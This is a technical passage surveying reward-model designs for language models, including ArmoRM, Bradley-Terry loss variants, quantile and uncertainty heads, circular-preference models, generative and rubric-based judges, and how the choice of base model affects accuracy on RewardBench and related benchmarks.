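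A developer can inspect the weights and the attribute scores to see why a response scored badly. *Zero-Shot Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting via Iterative Tree Search* (2025) uses ArmoRM to choose among rewrites of private text and cites this modular design as one reason for picking the model.

The evidence on accuracy is mixed. In tests by Liu and colleagues, ArmoRM scored higher than FsfairX, the plain reward model it extends, on RewardBench (90.4 to 84.7) and RewardBench 2 (66.5 to 62.9). But it scored lower on the other five benchmarks, including RMB (64.6 to 70.2). Over all seven, ArmoRM averaged 67.4 and FsfairX 67.5.

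ArmoRM's scores also lie close together. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining the internals of reward models, reports typical gaps of 0.02 to 0.10 between the better and worse response in a pair, compared with 4 to 10 for Skywork's 8B model. Skywork therefore subtracted at least as much as a typical gap when it lowered ArmoRM's scores for Magpie Air by 0.1.

The library also measures how far through the network the score gap between two responses reaches half its final size. In Skywork's model, this point comes about 90% of the way through for every type of pair. In ArmoRM, it comes earlier on average and varies much more from pair to pair. The *reward-lens* paper attributes this difference to ArmoRM's gating, but the two models also differ in training data and in how much of the network their developers trained.

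### Using the strength of a preference

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, compared ratings with preferences on equal terms. Three to five annotators judged each pair of HelpSteer2 responses as slightly better, better or much better. After dropping pairs with no clear winner or too much disagreement, the team had 7,118 pairs, each with a strength m of 1, 2 or 3. It then trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with three losses, where Δ is r_chosen − r_rejected:

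Plain: −log σ(Δ)

Margin: −log σ(Δ − m)

Scaled: −m · log σ(Δ)

Meta tried the margin loss for Llama 2 and later dropped it. The scaled loss instead gives more weight to strong preferences, so a pair with m = 3 has the same effect as three copies of the same pair with m = 1.

The team trained each version twice, starting once from the original language model and once from the reward model already trained on helpfulness ratings. These are the RewardBench scores:

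| Loss | Starting from the language model | Starting from the helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The helpfulness model had scored 93.0 before any of this extra training, so ratings and preferences work about equally well, and only the scaled loss improved on ratings alone. One more step produced the released model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward. The team took the change in weights between the helpfulness model and the scaled Bradley-Terry model and extended it by about half:

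θ = θ_rating + 1.52 · ( θ_scaled − θ_rating )

This raised the score by 0.4 points to 94.1, the highest on RewardBench in October 2024. The gain is within the benchmark's noise, and the team tried more than two dozen values before settling on 1.52.

The Nemotron model led Skywork's Gemma-2-27B model overall but scored 85.7 on Chat Hard, compared with 91.4 for Skywork's model. Wang and colleagues traced the difference to the test labels. The two models were within 2.2 points of each other on the parts of Chat Hard that people had labelled, but Skywork's model led by 11 to 19 points on the parts that GPT-4 had labelled. This is probably because the training data for Skywork's model includes pairs that GPT-4 wrote and judged.

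The second stage of training also removes the fixed scale. The helpfulness model's scores normally stay between 0 and 4, but the final model's scores on RewardBench responses ranged from −33.5 to 2.65. The team therefore recommends rating models for filtering data and Bradley-Terry models for reinforcement learning. It used its own Bradley-Terry model to train Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, whose score on Arena Hard, a chat test judged by GPT-4-Turbo, rose from 55.7 to 85.0. The trained model's responses were also 27% longer.

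### Uncertain scores and preserved text skills

A single score can hide disagreement. If half the annotators give a response 1 and the other half give it 4, a reward model trained with squared error learns to predict 2.5, a rating that nobody gave. QRM, which Dorka introduced in 2024, predicts quantiles instead. The 90% quantile is the value that 90% of ratings do not exceed. For a quantile τ, a prediction q and a rating a, the standard loss is

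L = τ · (a − q) if a ≥ q, and (1 − τ) · (q − a) if a < q

With τ = 0.9, a prediction that is one point too low adds 0.9 to the loss, and one that is a point too high adds 0.1. Training therefore pushes q upward until about 90% of ratings lie below it. In the example, the 10% and 90% quantiles would be 1 and 4, which makes the disagreement visible. But QRM still averages the distribution into one number to rank responses.

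URM, by Lou and colleagues (2024), predicts a mean μ and a spread s for each attribute. A common loss for such a pair of outputs is

L = (a − μ)² / (2s²) + log s

A large spread s reduces the penalty for a wrong prediction but adds a separate penalty, so a wide spread lowers the loss only where errors are frequent. A developer could send responses with a wide spread to a person for review. But s reflects how unpredictable the ratings were in the training data. A policy under training may well produce text unlike any of that data, and the loss does not make s grow on such text.

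GRM, from Yang and colleagues (2024), addresses a different problem. A new reward head starts with random weights, so its early gradients can damage useful features in the network underneath. GRM keeps the original word-prediction layer next to the reward head and trains both on the same hidden states:

L = (1 − α) · L_reward + α · L_text

L_reward is the Bradley-Terry loss, L_text measures how well the model can still generate good responses, and α sets the balance between them. Training can distort the hidden states only so far because they must remain useful for generating text. This may also preserve more of the base model's values. A GRM built on Gemma-2-2B scored 88.5 on RewardBench, a strong result for its size.

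### Preferences that run in a circle

All the designs so far give each response a single score, but some preferences can't be represented this way. Suppose three people rank three responses. Ana ranks them A > B > C, Ben ranks them B > C > A, and Cleo ranks them C > A > B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Scores that matched them would have to satisfy r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A, which is impossible.

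When two-thirds majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a reward model that minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% chance for each side of every pair. The differences r_A − r_B, r_B − r_C and r_C − r_A always add up to zero. The loss for each pair is the same convex (bowl-shaped) function of its difference, so the total is lowest when the differences are equal, which means they are all zero.

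Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replace the score with a list of coordinates. In the simplest version of their General Preference Model, response i has two coordinates, a_i and b_i, and

P(i preferred to j) = σ( a_i · b_j − b_i · a_j )

Swapping i and j reverses the sign, so the two probabilities add up to one. If A, B and C lie on a circle of radius 1, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, the expression in brackets is the sine of the angle from i to j. It equals 0.87 from A to B, B to C and C to A, so each response beats the next with a probability of 70%. The plain Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which each response i has coordinates (r_i, 1), because the expression then becomes r_i − r_j.

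The full model uses several pairs of coordinates and weights them by prompt, much as ArmoRM's gate does. It still needs only one pass through the network per response, or 16 passes for 16 responses. A model that reads two responses at a time would need 120 passes to compare every pair.

To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues built sets of circular preferences from UltraFeedback's ratings. Their model got 100% of the comparisons right, while a Bradley-Terry model got between 50% and 63%. A single score ranks the responses, so in a circle of three it can get at most two of the three comparisons right, and 63% is close to that limit. Because the team constructed the circles deliberately and tested on responses from the training set, the experiment shows that the model can represent circular preferences but doesn't show that they are common in real data.

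Results on ordinary preferences are less impressive. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Skywork's data, the General Preference Model scored 91.9 on RewardBench and the team's Bradley-Terry model scored 90.6. Skywork's plain reward model, trained from the same base model on nearly the same data, scored 93.1. The General Preference Model's gain over Bradley-Terry was larger on a much smaller Gemma model, where the score rose from 74.9 to 82.3.

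Zhang and colleagues also trained policies from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using both the General Preference Model and Bradley-Terry reward models. They compared the resulting policies in 12 settings on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4-Turbo chooses between responses. Policies trained with the General Preference Model had the higher win rate in all 12 settings, but in only two after a correction for response length. In the last round of one run, the General Preference Model policy wrote responses 65% longer than those of the Bradley-Terry policy. Much of the apparent improvement probably came from longer responses.

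### Small gains across benchmarks

Liu and colleagues' results on seven benchmarks allow a rough comparison between modified reward models and the plain ones they are related to.

| Reward model | Design | RewardBench | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | Plain | 84.7 | 67.5 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | Gated attributes | 90.4 | 67.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Plain | 92.5 | 70.1 |
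| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Plain | 93.1 | 69.1 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Mean and spread | 92.9 | 69.9 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | Quantiles | 93.1 | 69.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | Plain | 94.3 | 71.2 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.1 | Modified loss | 95.0 | 71.0 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Quantiles | 94.4 | 65.0 |

None of the modified models has a higher average than the best plain model in its group. Among the Gemma-2-27B models, both variants beat Skywork's plain version on RewardBench but not overall. Liu and colleagues limit this finding to this model series.

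The Gemma version of QRM also needs caution, because it beat Skywork's model on RewardBench 2 but scored close to chance on PPE preference (52.3) and RMB (53.4). The cause could be a software fault of the kind that affects Gemma-2 under default settings, or overfitting to RewardBench. The split is therefore little evidence about the effect of quantiles, which did no obvious harm in the Llama version.

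GRM is the best counterexample in these results. Its Llama-3-8B version averaged 69.1, 1.6 points above FsfairX, but it was trained on Skywork's data, so the gain may not come from the extra text loss. Overall, a new output format rarely seems to matter as much as better preference data, which gave Skywork's second generation far larger gains with the plain loss.

### How a written judgment becomes a score

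A generative reward model keeps the word-prediction layer and uses it to write a judgment. Wang and colleagues describe the basic form in *RRC*. The model receives the prompt and two responses, labelled A and B, and learns to produce the letter of the better one. The loss is the usual one for language models:

L = −log π( correct letter | prompt, response A, response B )

The model can also write an analysis before it gives the letter, so it can work through a calculation or check a claim first. A scalar reward model has to do this in one forward pass.

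Three well-known models write out their reasoning before judging responses. DeepSeek-GRM-27B, which is built on Gemma-2-27B and is unrelated to GRM, writes principles for judging the request, critiques the responses, and scores each one. It can repeat this several times and add up the scores, and a small extra model, MetaRM, can filter out poor critiques. J1-Llama, built on 8B and 70B Llama models, learned through reinforcement learning to reason before giving a verdict. RM-R1, built on Qwen models, writes its own criteria for a chat request but first works out a solution for a mathematics problem.

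The table sets them beside scalar reward models, again with Liu and colleagues' figures.

| Reward model | Type | RewardBench | PPE preference | PPE correctness | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1-Llama-8B | Generative | 85.7 | 60.3 | 59.2 | 73.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Scalar | 93.1 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 64.7 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B with MetaRM | Generative | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | – |
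| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | Scalar | 94.3 | 63.6 | 61.9 | 67.6 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-32B | Generative | 92.9 | – | – | 79.1 |
| J1-Llama-70B | Generative | 93.3 | 66.3 | 72.9 | 82.7 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 95.1 | 64.2 | 64.4 | 75.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 96.4 | 77.3 | 83.4 | 92.8 |

At equal size, the generative models do worse on RewardBench and better on RM-Bench, where the wrong answer often looks more polished. At 70B, the generative model is also well ahead on correctness. But Skywork's second-generation 8B model beats all of them in every column. The models differ in training data as well as type, so the table can't show which type is better.

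### The same data for both types

Two experiments that hold the preference labels fixed reached opposite results. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write out the annotators' reasons and then name the better response. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench. A version that wrote only the verdict scored 90.0, and the best scalar model trained directly on the same preferences scored 92.7. The team had only 6,600 examples with free-form explanations, and it trained the model to imitate those explanations rather than to find reasoning that leads to correct verdicts.

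The *RRC* experiments favour generative reward models over scalar ones. Wang and colleagues trained both types on the same HelpSteer3 comparisons, starting from the same 3B and 8B Llama models. At 3B, the generative model was clearly better at picking the right response on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. However, it also learned from the annotators' written reasons, while the scalar model received only their preference labels.

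This advantage largely disappeared when the team used the judgments to train a policy. The usual method compares each sampled response with a reference response and uses the probability of the letter A as the reward. If the judge model writes an analysis first, the analysis usually determines which letter it gives, so the probability is close to 0 or 1 even when the responses differ little in quality.

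*RRC* instead compares each sampled response with a few fixed responses to the same prompt, called anchors, which come from a reference policy. The reward is proportional to the number of anchors the response beats, so a response that beats six of eight anchors gets twice the reward of one that beats three. *RRC* can also repeat each comparison eight times and take the majority verdict.

The results below are for a Llama-3.1-8B policy that reasons before it answers, trained with 8B reward models.

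| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.4 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
| Scalar score | 33.2 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
| Generative, probability | 35.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
| Generative, wins against anchors | 39.4 | 58.1 | 55.4 | 47.8 |
| Generative, wins with eight votes | 41.3 | 59.8 | 56.9 | 48.6 |

Counting wins against anchors helped on every test and avoided the loss of knowledge on MMLU-Redux. Even a 3B generative model used this way led to an AlpacaEval 2 result of 35.8, compared with 33.2 for the 8B scalar model. This is the strongest evidence here for using written judgments in policy training. However, the main comparison doesn't include a scalar model whose scores were also turned into wins against anchors, so some of the gain may come from the anchors rather than the written judgments.

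Wang and colleagues also tried comparing the sampled responses with one another. The verdicts sometimes formed circles, as in the example with Ana, Ben and Cleo. The General Preference Model would preserve such a circle, but *RRC* breaks it by discarding the comparisons with the weakest majorities, because reinforcement learning needs a ranking.

### Judging by written criteria

A rubric is a list of criteria with weights, like a teacher's marking scheme. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, use rubrics with an ordinary language model that has no special training as a judge. For each pair of responses, the system, called OpenRS, lists the important differences and writes criteria that address them. The judge then gives every criterion a verdict v_k from −2 (the first response is much worse) to 2 (much better). A separate calculation combines the verdicts using the weights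 w_k:

s = Σ w_k · v_k / Σ w_k

Suppose the weights are 5 for accuracy, 2 for tone and 1 for brevity. If the first response is slightly more accurate than the second, slightly worse in tone and equally brief, its score is (5 − 2 + 0) / 8, or 0.375. For requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit, the system adds or subtracts a fixed amount.

OpenRS does not use a trained judge, but it still relies on human labels. Its criteria follow a general guideline, which the team improved through an automatic search. A language model proposed edits to the guideline, and the team kept the versions that best matched about 2,000 human preferences. This raised the score on RewardBench 2 from 85.4 to 90.7.

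| Judge or reward model | RewardBench 2 | PPE preference, Chinese part | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRS with Qwen3-235B | 90.7 | 82.3 | 93.0 | 91.6 |
| OpenRS with Qwen3-8B | 75.1 | 73.5 | 92.4 | 89.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 79.6 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.2 | 76.4 | 82.6 | 73.4 |

With the 235B judge, OpenRS leads on all four benchmarks, although only narrowly on RM-Bench and with a model almost 30 times the size of Skywork's. In a fairer comparison, between the two systems based on Qwen3-8B, OpenRS is far ahead on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, where one response is usually wrong and careful checking can reveal it. The scalar model is about three points ahead on the other two benchmarks. OpenRS's 8B judge did especially badly on precise instructions, scoring 26.9% on that part of RewardBench 2.

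Jia and colleagues at Alibaba also trained one of the company's policy models with each kind of reward. The average over five tests was 68.4 with a scalar reward model and 71.3 with OpenRS. Nearly three quarters of that gain came from one test, JudgeMark-v2, where the score rose from 43.8 to 54.4. The policy trained with OpenRS did slightly worse on EQ-Bench.

### Whether the reasons are reliable

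Written reasons are useful for oversight only if they are sound. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether they are, using models built on Qwen3 that wrote criteria, compared the responses on each criterion, and then gave a final verdict. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct verdict raised verdict accuracy from 72.8% to 74.9%, but accuracy on the individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The drop may have occurred because the model chose a winner first and then wrote criteria to match.

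To counter this, the team trained a separate model to judge one criterion at a time without seeing the final verdict, and rewarded agreement with its judgments. This, together with guidance from good example rubrics, raised accuracy to 65.8% on the criteria and 76.7% on the verdict. The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model converted human feedback into the reference answers for the criteria.

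*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to separate differences between responses that matter, such as a factual error, from those that usually don't, such as formatting. The 8B model scored 76.1 on RM-Bench, above ArmoRM's 67.7, but 86.1 on RewardBench, below ArmoRM's 90.4. The paper calls these results state of the art, but it leaves out Skywork's second-generation models, whose 8B Llama version scores more than ten points higher than RIGHTDIFF's model on each benchmark.

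### The cost of written judgments

*HelpSteer2-Preference* estimates that a scalar score takes about as much compute as generating one token, while a written judgment can take hundreds of tokens. The difference grows during policy training. With eight sampled responses, eight anchors and eight votes, *RRC* needs 512 judgments per prompt, while a scalar model needs eight scores. At 300 tokens per judgment, one pass through the 7,500 prompts in the *RRC* experiments would generate more than a billion tokens.

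Much of this computation is avoidable. Wang and colleagues found that a small number of anchors gave most of the benefit, and that very large numbers could reduce it slightly. Developers can also produce written judgments once, when labelling the preference data, and then train a scalar model on the labels, as Skywork largely did for its second generation. The extra computation of a generative model is easier to justify for best-of-N on a few important questions, particularly when the answers can be checked by reasoning.

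## How the base model affects accuracy

In December 2024, about half of the top 30 entries on the RewardBench leaderboard were built on a version of Llama-3. Developers may have chosen it for its accuracy, or because many others used it. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested how good this default was by training reward models from 40 chat models on the same data.

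### Forty base models on the same data

The models ranged from 0.5B to 10.3B parameters, the largest size that the University of Southern California team could train on its machines. The team trained each model in two ways. The first method used the Bradley-Terry loss and made one pass through the HelpSteer2-Preference pairs. The second used a squared-error loss and made two passes through the HelpSteer2 ratings, then combined the five predicted ratings into one score. The team tried ten learning rates for each model and method, so a base model was unlikely to do badly just because the learning rate didn't suit it.

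These are the RewardBench scores for the main instruction-tuned models:

| Base model | Parameters | Trained on ratings | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.2B | 67.8 | 55.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 78.6 | 66.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.6B | 78.0 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.1B | 80.8 | 70.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2B | 77.7 | 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6B | 86.5 | 76.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0B | 83.2 | 68.7 |
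| Llama-3-8B | 8.0B | 84.3 | 60.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.2B | 88.1 | 72.3 |
| Falcon3-10B | 10.3B | 85.9 | 57.7 |

Ahrabian and colleagues divided the models into three size groups, with boundaries at 3B and 6B, and compared the best model in each group with its Llama counterpart. They report gains of 3 to 14 percentage points. The smallest gain came from Qwen2.5-3B trained on ratings and the largest from Gemma-2-2B trained with Bradley-Terry. Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models consistently beat Llama models.

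The largest gains are partly due to size, since Gemma-2-2B has more than twice as many parameters as Llama-3.2-1B. When trained on ratings, Gemma-2-2B scored about the same as Llama-3.2-3B, which is closer to it in size but falls in the next group. Qwen2.5-1.5B also matched Llama-3.2-3B with half as many parameters, so size can't explain its result.

The Bradley-Terry scores are less informative because they mostly show which base models learn quickly from very little data. With about 7,000 pairs and 64 pairs per update, each run had only about 110 updates, and the team saw much more overfitting and instability than with ratings. Falcon3-10B scored 85.9 with ratings but 57.7, not far above chance, with Bradley-Terry. Skywork had reached 92.5 with Llama-3.1-8B and a Bradley-Terry loss, using 80,000 pairs.

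The larger models trained on ratings differed most in reasoning, where Gemma-2-9B scored 94.3, Qwen2.5-7B 90.7 and Llama-3.1-8B 84.7. Llama-3.2-3B scored only 59.3 in reasoning, against 85.3 for Qwen2.5-3B, but it beat Qwen2.5-3B in the other three categories. Xie and colleagues also got a low reasoning score when they trained Llama-3.2-3B on Skywork's data. Training can overcome this weakness, though, since Skywork's second-generation model built on Llama-3.2-3B averaged 93.0 on RewardBench after training on 26 million pairs.

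Since the whole study depends on RewardBench, the team also checked the benchmark's labels. Three doctoral students judged 50 of the pairs that the ten best reward models most often got wrong. Their majority vote matched the label 98% of the time, so the errors on these pairs seem to come from the models rather than from bad labels.

### Pretrained or instruction-tuned

A developer also has to choose which checkpoint of a model to start from. The Allen Institute for AI made this easier to study by publishing three stages of Tülu 3, which it built from the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the second adds DPO, and the last adds reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models from all three, as did Malik and colleagues for RewardBench 2.

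| Starting checkpoint | Ahrabian and colleagues, RewardBench | Malik and colleagues, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained only | 72.9 | 64.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after SFT | 84.2 | 68.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after DPO | 81.6 | 68.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B, final | 80.2 | 68.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 83.2 | 72.8 |

The scores in the first column come from training on ratings, and those in the second from Bradley-Terry training on a mix of about 350,000 pairs.

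Both studies found that reward models scored clearly lower when built on a pretrained checkpoint than on a fine-tuned one. In Ahrabian and colleagues' study, supervised fine-tuning raised the score by 11 points, mostly through Chat Hard (53.7 to 70.8) and Safety (64.7 to 84.9). In Malik and colleagues' study, the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B checkpoint scored 68.2 and the instruction-tuned one 73.3. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning helps by exposing the model to many examples of complex conversations and safe behaviour. This is plausible, since a model trained to refuse dangerous requests probably already represents the difference between a refusal and a dangerous answer. Pretrained checkpoints may also do worse because they have seen little of the chat template, including the closing marker whose hidden state the reward head reads. Neither group tested these explanations.

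Instruction tuning seems to add less to a reward model's knowledge than to its handling of questions with several equally valid answers. On RewardBench 2, the pretrained Llama checkpoint came within 0.5 points of the Instruct version in math and 2.3 points in factuality. It was 22 points behind in Ties, the domain that tests such questions.

The studies found different effects from the later training stages. Ahrabian and colleagues found that DPO and reinforcement learning lowered the score by 3% to 5% relative to the SFT checkpoint. Reasoning fell most, from 85.8 to 78.5, even though the last stage was meant to improve mathematics. They note that most of RewardBench's reasoning pairs test code. They suggest that training for human preferences may slightly damage other abilities, but call for further investigation. Malik and colleagues found that all three stages scored almost the same overall,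 though the later stages did better in math and factuality and worse in safety and focus.

One possible explanation is the amount of data. Malik and colleagues' training mix included the Tülu preference data, so a reward model that started from the SFT checkpoint still learned from the kind of comparisons used in the DPO stage. With a small dataset, the checkpoint's earlier training may matter more. The drop may also be specific to Tülu 3 or to one set of training runs. The evidence supports starting from an instruction-tuned checkpoint, but it doesn't show that the SFT stage is the best one. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had trained well beyond supervised fine-tuning, was one point below the Tülu SFT checkpoint in one study and 4.6 points above it in the other.

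### Similar averages, different strengths

Malik and colleagues also trained reward models from several bases on Tülu's preference data, Skywork's data and both together. These are the best RewardBench 2 results for each base model with the combined data:

| Base model | Average | Math | Factuality | Safety | Precise instructions | Ties | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 68.2 | 57.9 | 73.3 | 89.8 | 38.8 | 60.6 | 88.9 |
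| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.8 | 61.7 | 74.3 | 89.6 | 44.4 | 76.4 | 90.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.3 | 71.6 | 74.7 | 79.8 | 44.4 | 87.6 | 81.4 |
| Tülu 3 70B SFT | 72.2 | 67.8 | 80.8 | 86.9 | 36.9 | 83.1 | 77.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 76.1 | 69.9 | 81.3 | 88.4 | 41.9 | 88.3 | 86.5 |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B have nearly the same average score but different strengths. Qwen scores ten points higher in math, where it beats both 70B models, and about ten points lower in safety. The chat models differ in a similar way, since Qwen's instruction-tuned models are known for math. The domain scores are therefore more useful than the average to a developer who needs a reward model for one kind of task.

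The ranking also depends on the training data. The Llama-based model led the Qwen-based one by 5.7 points with Tülu's data alone and by 6.0 with Skywork's data alone. Combining the two datasets raised Qwen's best score by 8.8 points and Llama's by only 2.3. More than half of Qwen's gain came from Ties, which has 102 prompts, so the jump may be partly luck. The team also tuned its settings mostly on Tülu 3 8B SFT, and the other base models might have improved with more tuning.

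Moving from 8B to 70B added 3.3 points for Llama and 4.0 for Tülu, less than the 4.6 gained by choosing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over Tülu 3 8B SFT. Size still helps within a family: *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports RewardBench scores that rise steadily across Qwen2.5 models from 7B to 72B. Policies trained with the smaller reward models also lost more of their score when the evaluation corrected for writing style. *BaseReward* (2025), which studies reward models that judge both images and text, found diminishing returns from larger base models. On text alone, language models without image input did better than an image-capable model of similar size trained on the same text data.

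### Gemma-2 against Llama-3

Liu and colleagues trained Skywork's first reward models on Gemma-2 27B and Llama-3.1 8B, using four versions of their data for each. The Gemma-2 model scored 0.8 to 1.3 points higher on RewardBench with every version. That lead is small for a model more than three times as large, and it may come entirely from size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model family.

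The RewardBench leaderboard is also weak evidence about which family is better, because the base models differ in size. Among the reward models that Christian and colleagues studied, those built on Gemma-2-27B ranked third, fourth and sixth in September 2025, while those built on Llama-3.1-8B ranked 11th to 13th. The order reverses for GRM, the design that keeps the word-prediction layer, because its Gemma version is the smallest. The version built on Llama-3-8B ranked 20th, the one on Llama-3.2-3B 23rd, and the one on Gemma-2-2B 40th.

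Skywork's second generation allows a fairer test of base models because Liu and colleagues trained many of them on the same 26 million pairs. The table shows each resulting model's average score over seven benchmarks, with the size of its base model in brackets.

| Family | Up to 1B | 1.7B to 2B | 3B to 4B | 7B to 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 and 3.2 | 72.3 (1B) | – | 77.1 (3B) | 85.8 (8B) |
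| Gemma-2 | – | 74.0 (2B) | – | 82.8 (9B) |
| Gemma-3 | 76.3 (1B) | – | 77.1 (4B) | – |
| Qwen2.5 | – | – | – | 75.4 (7B) |
| Qwen3 | 70.9 (0.6B) | 75.2 (1.7B) | 77.8 (4B) | 79.3 (8B) |

Here Llama-3.1-8B comes first, three points ahead of the slightly larger Gemma-2-9B and ten ahead of Qwen2.5-7B. Ahrabian and colleagues found the reverse order. The three models rank the same way on RewardBench alone, with scores of 96.4, 95.0 and 91.7, so the choice of benchmark does not explain the reversal. The most obvious difference is the amount of data, which grew from thousands of examples to millions. Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 may learn faster from a small dataset, and Llama-3.1-8B may gain more from a very large one.

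The table doesn't show a general advantage for Llama, however. At 3B to 4B the families are nearly tied, and Gemma-3-1B is four points ahead of Llama-3.2-1B. Llama gains 8.7 points from 3B to 8B, compared with 1.5 points from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-8B. The 8B Llama model beats Qwen3-8B on all seven benchmarks, and its largest lead is ten points, on RM-Bench.

Liu and colleagues present the extra base models as evidence that their data works across families, but they don't explain the gap. The learning rate may be one cause. They used 3 × 10⁻⁶ for every final run, whatever the base model, and Malik and colleagues' experiments show that a poor rate can lower scores by several points. The dataset may also favor Llama-3.1-8B, because Skywork used a preliminary version of its reward model built on that base to test the data pipeline, and choices that worked well for it may have shaped the data. Both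 explanations are guesses, but training Qwen3-8B at several learning rates would be a simple test of the first.

A reward model's bias toward text like its base model's may also affect these comparisons. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models built on the same base model ranked its responses, or those of closely related models, slightly higher than other reward models did. The pattern held when the team separated the reward models by training data. This bias could raise or lower a benchmark score, depending on whether the favored responses are correct, so RewardBench 2 draws its responses from many models.

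### Predicting a good base model

Training a reward model from every candidate is expensive, so Ahrabian and colleagues tested whether they could identify the best base models in advance from published benchmark results. They compared their reward models' scores with the base models' results on more than 30 common tests, along with parameter counts and amounts of pretraining data. Results on many of the tests correlated with the RewardBench score at 0.8 or higher. The best single predictor was ANLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, using examples written to fool language models.

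These correlations are less useful than they look. The 40 models differ in size by a factor of 20, and large models tend to do better than small ones on almost everything. A developer usually has to choose among good models of similar size. The team therefore also measured how many of the *k* best base models appeared in the top *k* on each test:

C(k) = (number of models in both top-k lists) / k

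Even highly correlated tests had fairly low overlap in their top five. Using more tests adds limited information because they measure many of the same abilities. Five combined scales accounted for about 97% of the variation in the benchmark results.

The team then fitted a regression model that could use all the measurements. It kept only five: two coding tests (MBPP+ and HumanEval+), a test of recognising toxic text (ToxiGen), an instruction-following test (IFEval) and the number of parameters. On average, its predictions overlapped with the true top five to ten about 18% more than the best single test's predictions did. The selection makes sense because RewardBench measures code, safety and chat. But the team fitted the final regression to all 40 base models, several of them close relatives, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

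The average prediction error was 3.2%. The five best base models trained on ratings scored between 84.2 and 88.1, so an error of that size is enough to scramble their order. The team reduced it to 1.7% with estimates of what each model had read during pretraining. For each document in a sample of up to a million from GitHub, books, arXiv, Wikipedia and StackExchange, they calculated

S = (1/N) · Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

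This measure is the average log probability that the model gives the first N tokens, with N capped at 2,048. A high value may mean that the model saw the document in training, or just that it predicts text well, so the improvement doesn't show that the mix of pretraining data is what matters. With so many inputs and so few models, some of the improvement could also be overfitting.

Developers can thus use ordinary benchmarks to rule out weak base models, but not to choose reliably among the strongest. A short trial can help with that choice. The Southern California experiments took about 4,500 GPU-hours for some 800 training runs, or less than six GPU-hours per run on average, so comparing two or three candidates takes little compute. The trial should use as much of the intended preference data as possible, since the ranking of Llama, Gemma and Qwen changed with the dataset. If the reward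 model will be used to train a policy, the developer also has to consider whether the two share a base model.

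## How the base model shapes the values a reward model rewards

Benchmark accuracy gives little information about how a reward model scores answers to questions with no correct answer. Two reward models can both rank a working program above a broken one and still rank "love" and "freedom" in opposite orders when the question is which is greater. Researchers at the University of Oxford found that such differences vary with the base model, and traced one to the pretrained checkpoints.

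### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer. They call this exhaustive token search. Llama-3 has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma-2 about 256,000, and each token takes a separate pass through the network. The search ranks every token, so nobody has to choose in advance which answers to test. Most tokens make no sense as answers because the vocabulary includes word fragments, computer code, emoji and pieces of other languages.

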